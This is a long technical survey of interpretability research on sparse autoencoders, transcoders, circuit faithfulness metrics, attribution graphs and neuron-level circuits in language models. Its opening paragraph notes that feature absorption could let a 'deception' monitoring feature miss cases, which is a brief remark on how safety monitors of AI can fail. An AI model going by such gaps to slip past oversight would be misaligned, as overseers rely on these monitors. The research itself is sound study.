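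Absorption is hard to notice because researchers label a feature by reading text where it is active, so they don't see the words where it should be active but isn't. A researcher who used a "deception" feature to monitor a network could miss every case that a more specific feature had absorbed.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active at once. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where a single feature replaces the general feature completely. They tested only spelling, so the rate for concepts such as deception is unknown. But the increase with more features is a problem for refinement, because a larger SAE can have less error but less accurate general labels.

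### Features that combine simpler ones

Large SAEs can also merge concepts that smaller ones keep apart. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for every combination, and describe a blue square with one. The second description is sparser but no more accurate, and it doesn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

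Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. They tried to rebuild each of the 49,152 feature directions in a GPT-2 SAE from a list of 2,304 simpler ones, using four on average. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Many of the simpler directions resembled features in a small SAE trained on GPT-2 itself.

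To check that the parts made sense, the researchers gave descriptions of a feature's parts to the language model GPT-4o mini and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the features' directions, so something specific to each feature usually remained. A meta-SAE also has its own sparsity penalty, which could distort its parts in the same way as any other SAE's features. The experiment shows that many features can be broken down further, but it doesn't show that the network builds "Einstein" from these parts.

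Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be broken down further. They conclude that small SAEs fail to find such a set because they miss some features, and large SAEs fail because their features are often combinations of simpler ones. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever works best for the task, which amounts to treating SAEs as a case of multiple-models idealisation.

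### Error that more features do not remove

Even if every feature were easy to interpret, an SAE would still leave part of each activation unexplained. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who scaled SAEs to GPT-4, found that reconstruction error followed a power law plus a constant, according to Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. For an SAE with $n$ features, this has the form

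$$E(n) = c + a\,n^{-b}.$$

As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, but $c$ remains. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 results roughly fit this pattern. On average, each doubling reduced the error by 72% as much as the previous one. If that continued, the error would level off at about 0.96, more than a third of the smallest SAE's error.

Engels and colleagues split the remaining SAE error into the part that can be predicted from the original activation by a fitted linear formula and the rest, which they call nonlinear error. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 networks, adding features while keeping the number active at once the same reduced the predictable part but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

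The nonlinear error does not seem to consist of ordinary features that a larger SAE would learn. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error, the one trained on the nonlinear part had higher error and less interpretable features. Gao's team had suggested that the constant might come from dense structure in the activations, such as random noise. An explanation could safely omit noise that the network ignores, but leaving out the nonlinear error made the network's predictions worse in proportion to the error's size.

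Allowing more features to be active at once reduced the nonlinear error but made the description of each activation longer. A slower, more thorough search for the best feature strengths reduced the error only slightly, so a weak encoder is not the main cause. Predicting the error from the outputs of SAEs in earlier parts of the network reduced it more. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating when they claim that the nonlinear error would persist in much larger SAEs.

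### Agreement between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how far separate runs agree in practice. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of the two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible, and counted two matched features as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

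The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features on a Pythia network of 160 million parameters, with about 33,000 features each, and 30 per cent on Meta's Llama 3 network of 8 billion parameters, with about 131,000 each. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose varied only the number of features, and the shared percentage fell as the SAEs grew. Across nine training runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

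The number of shared features can grow even as the percentage falls. The 42 per cent in Pythia is about 14,000 features, and the 30 per cent in Llama is about 39,000, though the networks are too different for a fair comparison. Longer training increased agreement between runs. Runs also agreed more with the older SAE design, which penalises total strength, than with the Top-k design, even at the same sparsity. The Top-k refinement therefore avoids shrinkage but makes runs agree less.

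Many of the features that appeared in only one run were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single SAE will therefore miss interpretable features that would have appeared in another run, and can't tell from a clear label whether a feature will appear again.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that these disagreements between runs matter less than one might expect from the percentages. In many networks and SAE designs, the features that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they often covered the same few dimensions in every run.

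The weekday circle described earlier shows how this could happen. One SAE might cover the circle's plane with three features pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each feature in one SAE is 60 degrees from the nearest feature in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so Paulo and Belrose would count none of them as shared. But both sets of features span the same plane, so a researcher who reported the plane instead of the individual features would get the same result from both SAEs.

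### Lower error without better practical scores

Practical tests should reveal whether all these problems grow with size. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built SAEBench, which compares SAE designs and sizes on a range of tests as well as on reconstruction. One test uses eight collections of labelled text. It finds the single feature that best predicts each label and records how often that feature's predictions are right. A high score means that individual features match concepts people recognise. Other tests measure absorption, and check whether ablating features removes a chosen concept and whether an AI-written description of a feature predicts when the feature will be active.

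In Martin-Linares and Ling's summary of the results, larger SAEs consistently had lower reconstruction error, but their scores on practical tasks often levelled off or fell. Absorption is one likely reason. Suppose a general feature is active on all 1,000 examples of a concept in a small SAE, and narrower features take over 200 of them in a larger one. The larger SAE has lost no information, but its best single feature misses a fifth of the examples.

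SAEs that reconstruct equally well can also score differently on practical tests. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) compared two ways of computing feature strengths in SAEs with 65,536 features, trained on Qwen3-8B, an open language network from Alibaba. Both explained 77 per cent of the variance, but the standard design scored 66.7 per cent on the single-feature test and the new one scored 81.3 per cent.

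Extra features don't always improve even an SAE's fit to the network's behaviour. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs throughout several Qwen3 networks. The millions of features are the total across many SAEs, and the SAEs they compared had about 16,000 or 65,000 each. With the same number of features active, replacing the outputs of attention heads with the larger SAE's reconstructions preserved the network's performance less reliably than using the smaller one's. He, Wang and colleagues suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause but did not test for them.

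### Attempts at repair

Most repairs change what the SAE has to do during training. The best-known is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025. It orders its features and must reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first $m$ features each time. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $M$ is the list of group sizes, the error to minimise is

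$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2.$$

With groups of 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 features, for example, the first 1,000 must reconstruct the activations reasonably well on their own. If they include "starts with S" but not "short", the smallest reconstruction can't get the letter S from the "short" feature. Training therefore encourages "starts with S" to stay active on the word "short", while the larger groups can still add detail.

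Martin-Linares and Ling report that, on SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption, splitting and merging than other designs, with competitive reconstruction. These SAEs were also at or near the top in several practical tests, and their scores held steady or improved as the number of features grew. This is the best evidence that adding features can help when the training objective protects general features. It also shows that other designs decline partly because of how they are trained, not just because of their size.

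Matryoshka SAEs take more computation to train and can still contain redundant or combined features. The nesting also doesn't guarantee that two runs will find the same features. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to address this by repeatedly training a Matryoshka SAE with about 65,000 features on Gemma 2. After each run, they estimated how much each feature in the smallest group affected the network's loss, and kept the fewest features that together accounted for 90 per cent of the total effect. They then fixed those features' encoder directions and retrained everything else from scratch.

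After seven rounds, 197 features had survived the last two selections. SAEs built around these features scored better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests. But each round began with the previous round's encoder directions, so a feature's survival shows that it remained useful, not that independent runs would have found it. The 197 features are therefore weaker evidence of agreement between runs than the features that Paulo and Belrose found in all nine of their runs.

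Naihin and Stambler's repair deals with features that respond to the wrong property. A standard encoder's score depends on the activation's length as well as on how well its direction matches the feature's. An activation of length 10 with a similarity of 0.2 scores 2, while one of length 2 with a similarity of 0.9 scores only 1.8. But most modern transformers rescale the residual stream before each component reads it, which discards the length. The standard SAE therefore spends many features on long activations, whatever their content. The new encoder computes

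$$s_i = e^{b}\lVert x \rVert^{a} \cos(x, w_i) + b_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction and training chooses $a$ and $b$. Setting $a$ to 1 gives the standard score, and setting it to 0 ignores length. Training settled on about 0.26, at which the two activations above score about 0.36 and 1.08 (with $b$ and $b_i$ at zero), so the better match wins.

Adding features alone did not solve the problem. When Naihin and Stambler gave a standard SAE three times as many features, the share of dead ones rose from 77 to 89 per cent, so it had only about 1.4 times as many live ones. The new encoder scored higher on seven of the eight collections of labelled text. The exception was sentiment, perhaps because length carries useful information there. But the new encoder did not make the typical feature easier to explain. When one AI system described a sample of features and another used the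 descriptions to predict their activity, about a fifth of the features passed with either encoder.

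## Running the network with its interpretability model in place of its parts

To test whether an SAE's errors affect a network's predictions, researchers run the network on some text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and run the remaining layers on that reconstruction. If the network predicts nearly as well as before, the SAE has kept most of the information the later layers use.

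### Loss recovered and equivalent compute

The usual score compares the damage done by the SAE with the damage done by removing the activations altogether. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines this score, the loss recovered, as

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L}{L_0 - L},$$

where $L$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_0$ is its loss when the researcher sets the activations to zero.

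Suppose these losses are 3.0, 3.35 and 10.0. The SAE has recovered 1 − 0.35/7, or 95 per cent, of the loss. The score is high partly because setting activations to zero raises the loss so much. If zeroing them had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE would have scored 82.5 per cent. The increase of 0.35 with the SAE in place means that the network typically gives the correct next token a probability about 30 per cent lower than it does without the SAE.

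Differences of this size can separate a strong network from a much weaker one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard SAEs raised the loss of nine networks by 0.08 to 0.24. The largest increase was in a Pythia network with 6.9 billion parameters, where inserting one SAE raised the loss from 2.97 to 3.20. A Pythia network with 1.4 billion parameters, about a fifth as many, had a loss of 3.19 without an SAE.

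Researchers can also state the loss as equivalent training compute, the amount of computation needed to train a network from scratch to the same loss. This approach comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4. The Pythia networks all trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller one took roughly a fifth as much computation as the larger. By this measure, using the SAE is equivalent to losing about four-fifths of the larger network's training compute. This measure requires a family of similar networks for comparison, and two networks with the same average loss may still make different mistakes.

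Neither measure shows whether the features are good explanations. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a good balance of sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient.

### How errors grow through later layers

A substitution at one layer disturbs every layer after it. If researchers make substitutions at several layers, each later one receives activations that the earlier ones have distorted. Suppose each of 16 layers adds an error one tenth the size of the activation, in a direction unrelated to the other errors. The errors partly cancel, so the total is 40 per cent of the activation's size. But if each layer also magnifies the error it receives by 20 per cent, the total is nearly 280 per cent.

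Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured the effect of a single substitution at each of eight of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. They give losses in bits, where one bit is about 0.69 of the units used above. Without a substitution, the network's loss was 5.3 bits.

| Layer with the SAE | Loss (bits) | Same top token as the network |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8% |
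| 12 | 12.1 | 14.7% |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36.2% |
| 28 | 7.8 | 49.6% |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67.0% |

An early substitution might do more damage because SAEs are worse at early layers or because more layers follow it. To separate these explanations, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the normal and altered runs after each later layer. SAEs at layers 24 to 30 caused less initial distortion, and later layers barely increased it. At layers 4 and 8, the initial distortion was larger and grew sharply within one or two layers, so both explanations were partly right.

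The choice of layer made much less difference in GPT-2, so the pattern isn't universal. The damage also depends on the SAE and how researchers use it. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 strongest features for each token, even with SAEs not trained that way. Using the SAE at their best layer raised the loss by 0.9 bits, whereas *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an increase equal to 0.13 bits for the closely related Llama 3.1.

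### A certificate for an SAE

A measurement on a sample of text may not hold for text outside the sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore used the SAE version of a network to calculate an upper limit on the original network's loss over all text of the same kind. With 95 per cent confidence, for example,

$$R \le \hat{R}_{\text{SAE}} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + s.$$

Here $R$ is the original network's loss. The first term on the right is the measured loss of the SAE version, which may use only features that appeared in an earlier sample of text. The second is the average change in loss that the SAE causes. The third covers new text that needs a feature missing from the earlier sample, where $\hat{\eta}$ is how often this happens and $\Delta$ is the most it could change the loss. The last term, $s$, allows for sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal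 keep $\Delta$ finite by mixing every prediction half and half with a uniform guess.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, $\Delta$ is about 17 bits, and the first three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 17 × 0.0029, or 0.05. With 10,000 passages, sampling error adds 0.75, so the limit is about 7.9 bits. This is lower than 16.97 bits, the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, so the SAE passes. At layer 16 the first three terms alone come to 17.05 bits, so that SAE would fail even with more text.

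A researcher who only wanted an upper bound on the network's loss could measure the loss directly and get a tighter bound, about 5.5 bits. The certificate is useful because it tests whether the SAE version is close enough to the network to support a conclusion about the network. But doing better than uniform guessing is a very low standard. The SAE at layer 20 can meet it with enough text, even though the altered network chose the same top token as the original only 36 per cent of the time.

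The result also depends on how much text researchers use to list the features. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal increased this sample from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens, the limit for layer 30 fell from 12.1 to 7.9 bits, though the SAE had not changed. They also randomly reassigned the strengths to different features, keeping the same number active. The change in loss became much larger, which shows that it matters which features are active, not just how many. They point out that this doesn't show the features mean anything to people, because reassigning strengths within an uninterpretable set would have the same effect.

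### Testing a circuit by overwriting everything else

A circuit is made of the network's own parts, so researchers instead test it by leaving it running and overwriting everything outside it. The most studied example is GPT-2's circuit for indirect-object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues described in 2022. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 predicts "Mary". The circuit consists of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads. Heads called name movers copy a name to the output, and other heads use the repetition of "John" to keep the name movers from copying "John".

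Wang and colleagues overwrote the other heads with their average activations on sentences of the same form with three different names. These averages preserve what the sentences have in common, such as the need for a name, but not which name is repeated. The researchers then measured the lead of the correct name over the wrong one in the network's output scores, before and after overwriting:

$$\frac{\text{lead with only the circuit intact}}{\text{lead in the whole network}} \times 100.$$

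For example, if the lead falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the circuit has recovered 87 per cent of it, the reported figure.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, is a stricter test. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some changes to the input shouldn't affect a given part. If a head only tracks which of two names is repeated, replacing its activation with its activation on any other sentence with the same pattern should work equally well. The researcher makes all the swaps that the hypothesis allows and checks whether the behaviour persists. The full test treats every path through the network separately. GPT-2 has 24 attention and MLP components, and a path can go through or around each one, so there are about 17 million paths before counting individual heads.

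Less strict tests involve many choices, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much these affect the score. Researchers have to decide:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to overwrite a part's whole output or only one of its connections
- what values to use as replacements
- whether to overwrite at every word or only some
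- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
- whether to overwrite the circuit or everything else

The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination. For Wang's circuit, some combinations gave scores below zero and others gave scores above 100 per cent, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the whole network did. Overwriting individual connections at specific words, which best matches Wang's description of the circuit, gave a median well above 100 per cent.

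Even the order of the arithmetic affects the score. Suppose the network's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the leads before dividing the circuit's by the network's gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing before averaging gives 75 and 200 per cent, for an average of 138 per cent. Scores on individual sentences also varied widely, so a good average can hide cases where the circuit's lead is far larger or smaller than the network's.

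Whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on the test. Miller and colleagues studied a small transformer compiled from a human-written program that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. The program uses one connection only to pass along each character's position. Setting this connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing it with the value from another text has no effect, because positions are the same in every text. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under the first test but not the second. Three automatic search methods found exactly the correct circuit once the researchers defined "correct" by the same kind of test that the methods used. Circuits can thus be well defined, but only relative to a stated test, and scores from different tests aren't comparable.

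Overwriting the circuit itself can also mislead, because other parts may compensate. GPT-2 has backup name movers that become active when the main ones fail. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that overwriting the main name movers had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups, so the backups seemed more important. When they held later heads at their normal values to prevent compensation, the effects were 1.16 for the main name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

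### Reproducing mistakes as well as correct answers

A circuit can pass these tests by performing the task well, even if it doesn't explain everything the network does. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits also give the network's wrong answers. They used average activations as replacements and found that four circuits for indirect-object identification matched 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of GPT-2's correct choices but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its mistakes. Wang's circuit recovered 96 per cent of the lead in this version of the test but reproduced only 15 per cent of the mistakes.

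Overall agreement hides this problem because mistakes are rare. In one set of 26,000 sentences, GPT-2 made 225 mistakes, so a circuit that always chose the correct name would agree with it more than 99 per cent of the time. When GPT-2 makes a mistake, it often prefers the wrong name only narrowly, so a small disturbance can reverse its choice. But some of the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that GPT-2 preferred just as narrowly.

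They then searched for attention heads omitted from Wang's circuit that would help it explain the network's mistakes. Adding 63 combinations of head and word position raised the share of these mistakes that the circuit reproduced on new sentences from 14 to 75 per cent. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Adding the same number of random combinations helped less. In one sentence, the restored heads changed which name the name movers attended to, so that the circuit predicted "Courtney", as the network did, instead of the correct "Sara".

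This is good evidence that adding parts can improve an explanation. The original score was already 96 per cent, so it would have given researchers little reason to look for these heads. The heads matter because Zhang and colleagues asked specifically why the network fails. Giving mistakes more weight during an automatic search was less effective. It raised agreement on mistakes from 9 to 37 per cent but reduced agreement on correct answers from 99 to 91 per cent.

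### The MIB benchmark

A shared benchmark can at least ensure that researchers test different methods in the same way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) uses indirect-object sentences, two-digit arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with fixed replacement inputs for each task. Each method has to produce a series of circuits, rather than just one, containing from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the network's connections.

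For a circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections, they define faithfulness as

$$f(k) = \frac{m(k) - m_0}{m_1 - m_0},$$

where $m(k)$ is the circuit's lead for the correct answer, $m_1$ is the whole network's lead, and $m_0$ is the lead when everything has been overwritten. They then calculate two scores across all sizes:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

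CPR measures how well a circuit performs the task, and higher is better. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the network's, and 0 is best. A circuit with $f = 1.5$ raises CPR more than a perfect match would, but it raises CMD as much as a circuit with $f = 0.5$ does. CMD is therefore the better measure of the gap between a circuit and the network.

The best method overall was a form of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of overwriting each connection. Its CMD was 0.03 on GPT-2's indirect-object task, compared with 0.75 for random circuits, and 0.22 on difficult science questions with Llama 3.1. Overwriting each connection in turn measures the effects exactly, but that method did much worse on one small Qwen network, with a CMD of 0.49 compared with 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it used fewer examples, and that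 the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together.

A low CMD doesn't guarantee that a small circuit works. If a method's circuits failed completely until they included 3 per cent of the connections and then matched the network perfectly, its CMD would be only 0.03.

MIB's second set of tests measures whether researchers can find an intermediate step of a calculation inside the network. To compute 17 + 25, for example, a person carries a 1. If researchers replace the network's representation of that step with the one from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The best average accuracy across layers on this test was 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 and 33 per cent for Gemma 2. Locating the chosen answer to a science question was easier, and the best averages were 88 per cent. SAE features did no better than the network's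 own dimensions in these tests.

Some scores rose in a later competition that used MIB, reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). Combining four search methods raised CPR for GPT-2's indirect-object task to 2.43, from 1.85 for the earlier form of attribution patching. At 2.43, the circuits favoured the correct answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the whole network did. Raising CPR this far helps researchers find the parts that promote an answer, but it doesn't bring the circuits closer to the network's behaviour. Another entry kept only connections whose estimated effect had a consistent sign across samples. It had some of the lowest CMD scores, though it did badly on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1.

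Vaidyanathan and colleagues added tests of whether removing a circuit stops the network from performing the task and leaves its other abilities intact. Their search method overwrites heads in sets, so it can detect backup heads. On MIB it beat another recent method on these tests and on CMD. Success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on the others. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for comparing circuits, reports results for each kind separately because a circuit that recovers the behaviour may be of little use in applications.

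### Replacing every MLP with features

The circuits tested so far mostly consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, which often do several unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead built circuits from sparse features by replacing all of a network's MLPs. They studied an 18-layer research network and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a companion study describes the findings on Claude.

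They began by training a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to many layers. If $a^{j}$ lists the strengths of the features that read at layer $j$, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{j=1}^{\ell} W^{j \to \ell} a^{j},$$

where the matrix $W^{j \to \ell}$ holds those features' contributions to layer $\ell$. Training minimises the error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for the research network had 10 million features, with 88 active on a typical token, and its average normalised error was about 11.5 per cent.

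Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model. Attention still works as usual, but each layer receives activations altered by the earlier estimates. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top token matched the research network's on 50 per cent of test prompts. This share rose with the number of features and was higher than with a separate transcoder for each layer. The test covered only tokens that the network predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it excluded the network's mistakes. Agreement would probably be higher on easier tokens.

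Matching the network half the time isn't good enough to explain a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They record the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate at every layer and token, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze two things at their values from the network's run on that prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The local replacement model's activations and output then match the network's exactly.

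This match is guaranteed however poor the features are, so it is not evidence that they explain the output. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the features account for 7. The error term is 3, and the total is 10. If the features accounted for nothing, the error term would be 10 and the total would still be correct. The match can fail after an intervention because the error term stays fixed. If the intervention makes the MLP output 4 while the features give 6, the local replacement model still adds 3 and gives 9.

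### Reading an attribution graph

With attention and rescaling frozen, each feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. If one feature contributes 3, a token contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes −0.5, the total input is 4. Researchers can draw each contribution as an arrow in an attribution graph.

For example, the research network completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the first letters of those words, and these lead to a feature for saying "DAG". A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour. They then group related features by hand.

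Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of inputs to the important nodes that come from features or tokens. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to tokens without meeting an error term. If each step in a chain of three is 80 per cent explained, completeness is 80 per cent, but only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the influence can be traced back to the start. In one example graph, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. On average, switching to cross-layer features improved the scores more than adding features did, and the gains from adding features shrank as more were added.

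Cross-layer features also make graphs shorter. On a prompt about countries and capitals, separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it may be less faithful. The longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the network works that way, the shorter graph omits that interaction.

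Some graphs explain very little. Claude refused a request for malware in which the letters were a jumble of capital and small, but nearly all the nodes on the jumbled text were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. Frozen attention causes a different problem. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier text but not why attention selected it, which is the interesting part of the computation. Replacing the MLPs with more features wouldn't help, because the missing step is in the attention heads.

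### Whether interventions agree with the graph

If a graph describes the network correctly, it should predict what happens when researchers change a feature in the network itself. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly, was 0.72, so graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others.

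With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another follows almost automatically from how researchers calculate the graph, so only the indirect effects are a real test of it. This makes the test easier to pass than it may seem. To get a clear effect on the output, the researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength instead of switching it off. They suspect this is because an intervention captures only part of the mechanism.

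A harder test is to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the network, then compare how all later activations change. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they agreed much less after further layers. Larger transcoders predicted the direction of the changes about as well as smaller ones or slightly worse, and they made larger errors in predicting the size.

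Adding features to the transcoder therefore reduced reconstruction error, raised automated interpretability scores and increased agreement on the top token, but it did not improve predictions of how the network responds to interventions. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in the predicted size of these responses comes from freezing the rescaling factors. The network recalculates these factors after a change, which can limit how far the change grows, while the local replacement model keeps the old ones. If they are right, improving the predictions will require changing how the replacement model handles rescaling.

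## Neurons, learned features and weight components compared as units of explanation

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because most single neurons seemed to have several unrelated meanings. In 2026, three teams argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. If they are right, learned features looked successful partly because they were compared with a badly chosen alternative. Neurons also avoid two of the problems described earlier, because they have no reconstruction error and everyone who studies a network finds the same ones.

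### Circuits built from neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) compared circuits built from different parts of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had used MLP outputs, the values that an MLP adds to the residual stream. This paper used the neurons' activations, before the MLP's second weight matrix mixes them. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages the network to represent different things in different neurons, but nothing similar separates the values in the MLP's output. Circuits built from neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

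The network's task was to make a verb agree with its subject. After "The parents", for example, it should prefer "are" to "is". Arora and colleagues estimated each neuron's influence on this choice from 300 pairs of sentences, kept the most influential neurons as the circuit, and tested it on 40 new pairs. They calculated faithfulness with the same formula as the MIB benchmark, and added a second score for how much of the behaviour survives without the circuit:

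$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{rest}} - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the correct verb's lead in the whole network, $m_0$ is its lead when every neuron has its average value, and $m_{\text{rest}}$ is its lead when only the circuit is overwritten. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If $m_1$ is 4, $m_0$ is 0.5 and $m_{\text{rest}}$ is 0.6, completeness is about 0.03.

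The result also depends on how researchers estimate influence. The usual method multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient (the rate at which the lead changes with the activation), averaged over several steps. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which temporarily treats the network's nonlinear parts as fixed multipliers. For example, Llama's MLPs use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = 2$, the function returns 1.76. The ordinary gradient there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is too high. RelP fixes $\sigma(x)$ at 0.88 and multiplies it by 2, which gives the correct 1.76.

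With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, and circuits of SAE features for the same MLPs had to be about as large. The setup slightly favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error. Even so, training an SAE gave no clear advantage over using neurons on this task.

However, the sentences followed only four templates, and the overwritten neurons were set to their average values over similar sentences. The 200 neurons therefore explain only the choice between a singular and a plural verb, not everything the network does to predict the verb. The connections between neurons were also much harder to simplify. Starting from 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80 per cent faithfulness.

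They also traced how the network answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Anthropic researchers had used a cross-layer transcoder to find the same groups in a different network. When Arora and colleagues suppressed the Texas group, the network named the capital of another state. Changing any group except the one for "state" altered the top answer.

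This is good evidence that the chosen neurons behave as described, but the diagram leaves out 91 per cent of the neurons the method found. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project that took about 20 hours, reported a similar result in Google's Gemma 2. Most of the model's neurons looked dense and polysemantic, but the few with the most influence on a particular answer were easier to interpret.

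### Whether a neuron has one main job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata made the broader claim that most neurons are understandable without any decomposition. He calls this "a working hypothesis". Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and would benefit if networks proved easy to interpret.

Cammarata argues in part that researchers misread the best-known examples of superposition. He and Chris Olah found the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car feature, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects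 a V shape common to both.

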